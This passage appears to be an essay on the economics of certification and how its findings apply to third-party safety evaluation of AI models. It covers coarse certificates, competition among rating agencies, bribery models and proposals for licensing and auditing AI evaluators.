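Pollrich and Wagner give a reason for certifiers to publish less. In their model, a patient certifier reveals everything it knows, because full disclosure earns it the most and its future profits are worth more than any bribe. A somewhat less patient certifier can stay honest only by revealing less.

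For example, suppose half of all products are good and worth 100, and the rest are worthless. If certificates reveal quality exactly, the producer of a worthless product would pay a bribe of up to 100 for a false one. Suppose instead that the certifier gives gold certificates to a random half of the good products and silver to everything else. A third of the silver products are good, so they sell for about 33. A false gold certificate then raises the price by only 67, so the largest possible bribe falls by a third.

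Buyers learn less as a result, because they can't tell which silver products are good. Pollrich and Wagner find that vaguer certificates can leave society better off, but they say this isn't a general result and depends on what consumers believe.

A grade such as "acceptable" would not distinguish a comfortably safe AI model from a borderline one, and a developer whose model would fail would still have a reason to want a false pass. In Gujarat, auditors under the old rules put most of their particle readings just below the limit.

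### Do more evaluators help?

If only a few organisations can evaluate frontier models, encouraging more to do so may not reduce leniency, judging by evidence from other industries. *Certifier Competition and Product Quality* (Bizzotto, 2013) describes a 2011 study by Becker and Milbourn, which found that as the rating agency Fitch entered different parts of the market for corporate ratings, the existing agencies' ratings became less informative and friendlier to issuers. Vehicle inspections were also more lenient where garages faced more competition.

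But the type of competitor seems to matter. Xia found that an existing agency's ratings became stricter and more responsive to new information after the arrival of Egan-Jones, a rating agency that investors pay. In another study that Duflo and colleagues cite, Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

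A likely explanation is that an agency competing for issuers can win business by being lenient, while one competing for investors has to be useful to them. This doesn't explain everything, because S&P set higher standards than the existing agencies when it began rating insurers, according to a study by Doherty and others. Still, the difference between Fitch and Egan-Jones suggests that people who want more evaluators should first ask who will hire them.

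Lo (2012) shows in *Reputation and Competition among Information Intermediaries* how competition for issuers can encourage raters to lie even when the public always discovers a false rating. In the model, issuers choose at most one rater and pay only for a good rating, and a rater that lies loses all its future business.

A simplified example shows how competition between raters can lead to leniency. Suppose a good rating is worth 10 to any firm, half of firms are good and the discount factor is 0.8. A single honest rater charges good firms 10 and earns 5 per period on average, so its future business is worth 20. A bad firm would pay at most 10 for a false rating, so the rater stays honest. If a rival forces the fee for good firms down to 4, the rater's future business is worth at most 8, and it gains by selling a false rating for 10.

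Competition doesn't remove this temptation, because it can't push the price of a false rating below what the rater expects to lose by lying. It therefore reduces the reward for honesty more than the reward for lying. Strausz's case for a single large certifier rests on a similar loss of future profits.

Bizzotto reaches a more favourable conclusion. In this model, a firm can hire one agency or two, but it always hires both, because a second good rating raises the price of its product and testing costs the agencies nothing. Buyers then assume that a missing rating was a bad one, so the firm needs two good ratings to sell at any price above zero.

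Suppose half of all agencies are corrupt, and each test wrongly passes a bad product 20% of the time. An honest agency that runs two independent tests, and requires the product to pass both, passes a bad product 4% of the time. A corrupt agency sells a pass whenever the product fails a test, so it passes every bad product. On average, then, a single agency running both tests passes 52% of bad products.

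Now suppose two agencies run one test each, and each corrupt agency demands the full value of a good rating. The firm won't pay one agency if the other will fail the product, and buying both ratings would cost more than they are worth. Only 20% of bad products then get two passes. If corrupt agencies ask for less, so that the firm can afford to bribe both, the figure rises to 36%, which is still lower than with one agency.

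Bizzotto finds that two agencies lead firms to make better products when reputation does little to restrain the agencies, but one agency can be better when agencies care a lot about their future reputation. A single agency suffers all the damage from ruining its reputation. When there are two, the other agency suffers part of the damage, because buyers trust the pair less. In AI evaluation, lenient evaluators seem unlikely enough to be exposed that two may well be better than one, provided they judge the same claim. But tests are free in Bizzotto's model, and evaluating an AI system takes a lot of skilled work, so a developer might hire only one evaluator unless customers or a regulator insisted on two reports.

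*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) makes a case for a market of private regulators. Governments would set safety targets and license the regulators, and every AI company would have to hire one. Competition might then lead to better ways of detecting unsafe behaviour. In its model, a regulator decides whether to invest in good detection, and companies see that decision before choosing how safe to be.

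Whether a regulator invests in detecting unsafe companies depends on how the government pays it. The government could pay a bounty for each unsafe company caught. But if good detection deters companies from being unsafe, the regulator catches nobody and earns nothing, so it stops investing. Bova and colleagues instead recommend "vigilant incentives", which pay a regulator unless it missed unsafe behaviour that it should have caught.

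Suppose the government pays a regulator 2 per company and good detection costs the regulator 1. A regulator that invests in good detection keeps 1 if the company is safe. One that doesn't invest keeps 2 unless the government discovers that it missed something. If the companies it oversees are unsafe, investing leaves it better off only if the government discovers more than half of its failures. The government therefore can't hand over all of its expertise to the market.

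Although companies would choose their regulators under this proposal, the model matches each company with one. It therefore shows how a government could reward careful regulators, but it doesn't test whether companies would choose lenient ones. It also has 50 companies and 50 regulators, far more than exist in frontier AI.

### What the proposals would change

The schemes differ most in who chooses and pays the evaluator:

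| Scheme | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's old rules | The plant | The plant | The state regulator, mostly as a formality |
| Gujarat's experiment | A lottery | A central pool | Engineering colleges |
| Koivula and Tlaie | A common fund | Developers, through the fund | Accreditation bodies |
| Bova and colleagues | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer and the government | The government |
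| Brundage and colleagues | Not fixed, but standard terms would discourage shopping for a mild auditor | Not fixed, but they urge alternatives to payment by the developer | An "auditor of auditors" |

The "auditor of auditors" would be a nonprofit modelled on the body that has overseen American accountants since the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. The government would approve its standards, and the nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation. If it could read one evaluator's full reports on several developers, it could notice when the evaluator described the same fault more mildly at one of them. Evaluators might try to capture the nonprofit too, since it would need to recruit from the same small group of specialists. Staff from METR, Apollo and Transluce are among the proposal's many co-authors, although they and their employers may not endorse all of it.

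Koivula and Tlaie note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires independent assessments in some situations. Compulsory assessment weakens a developer's threat to go without an evaluator, but the developer can still threaten to switch evaluators if it is allowed to choose its own.

Most of these rules address an evaluator's relationship with each developer separately. They do little about an evaluator that finds a fault at one developer and realises that it missed the same fault at another. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit findings should state their assumptions and expire when these no longer hold. This would help because an evaluator would lose less by reporting a new fault if its earlier clean report had already expired.

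An accreditation body could require an evaluator that finds a serious fault to recheck its recent reports on other developers. It could also promise not to punish evaluators that promptly correct their reports. That promise might make evaluators less careful the first time, so it should cover only faults that the tests listed in the original report could not have found.
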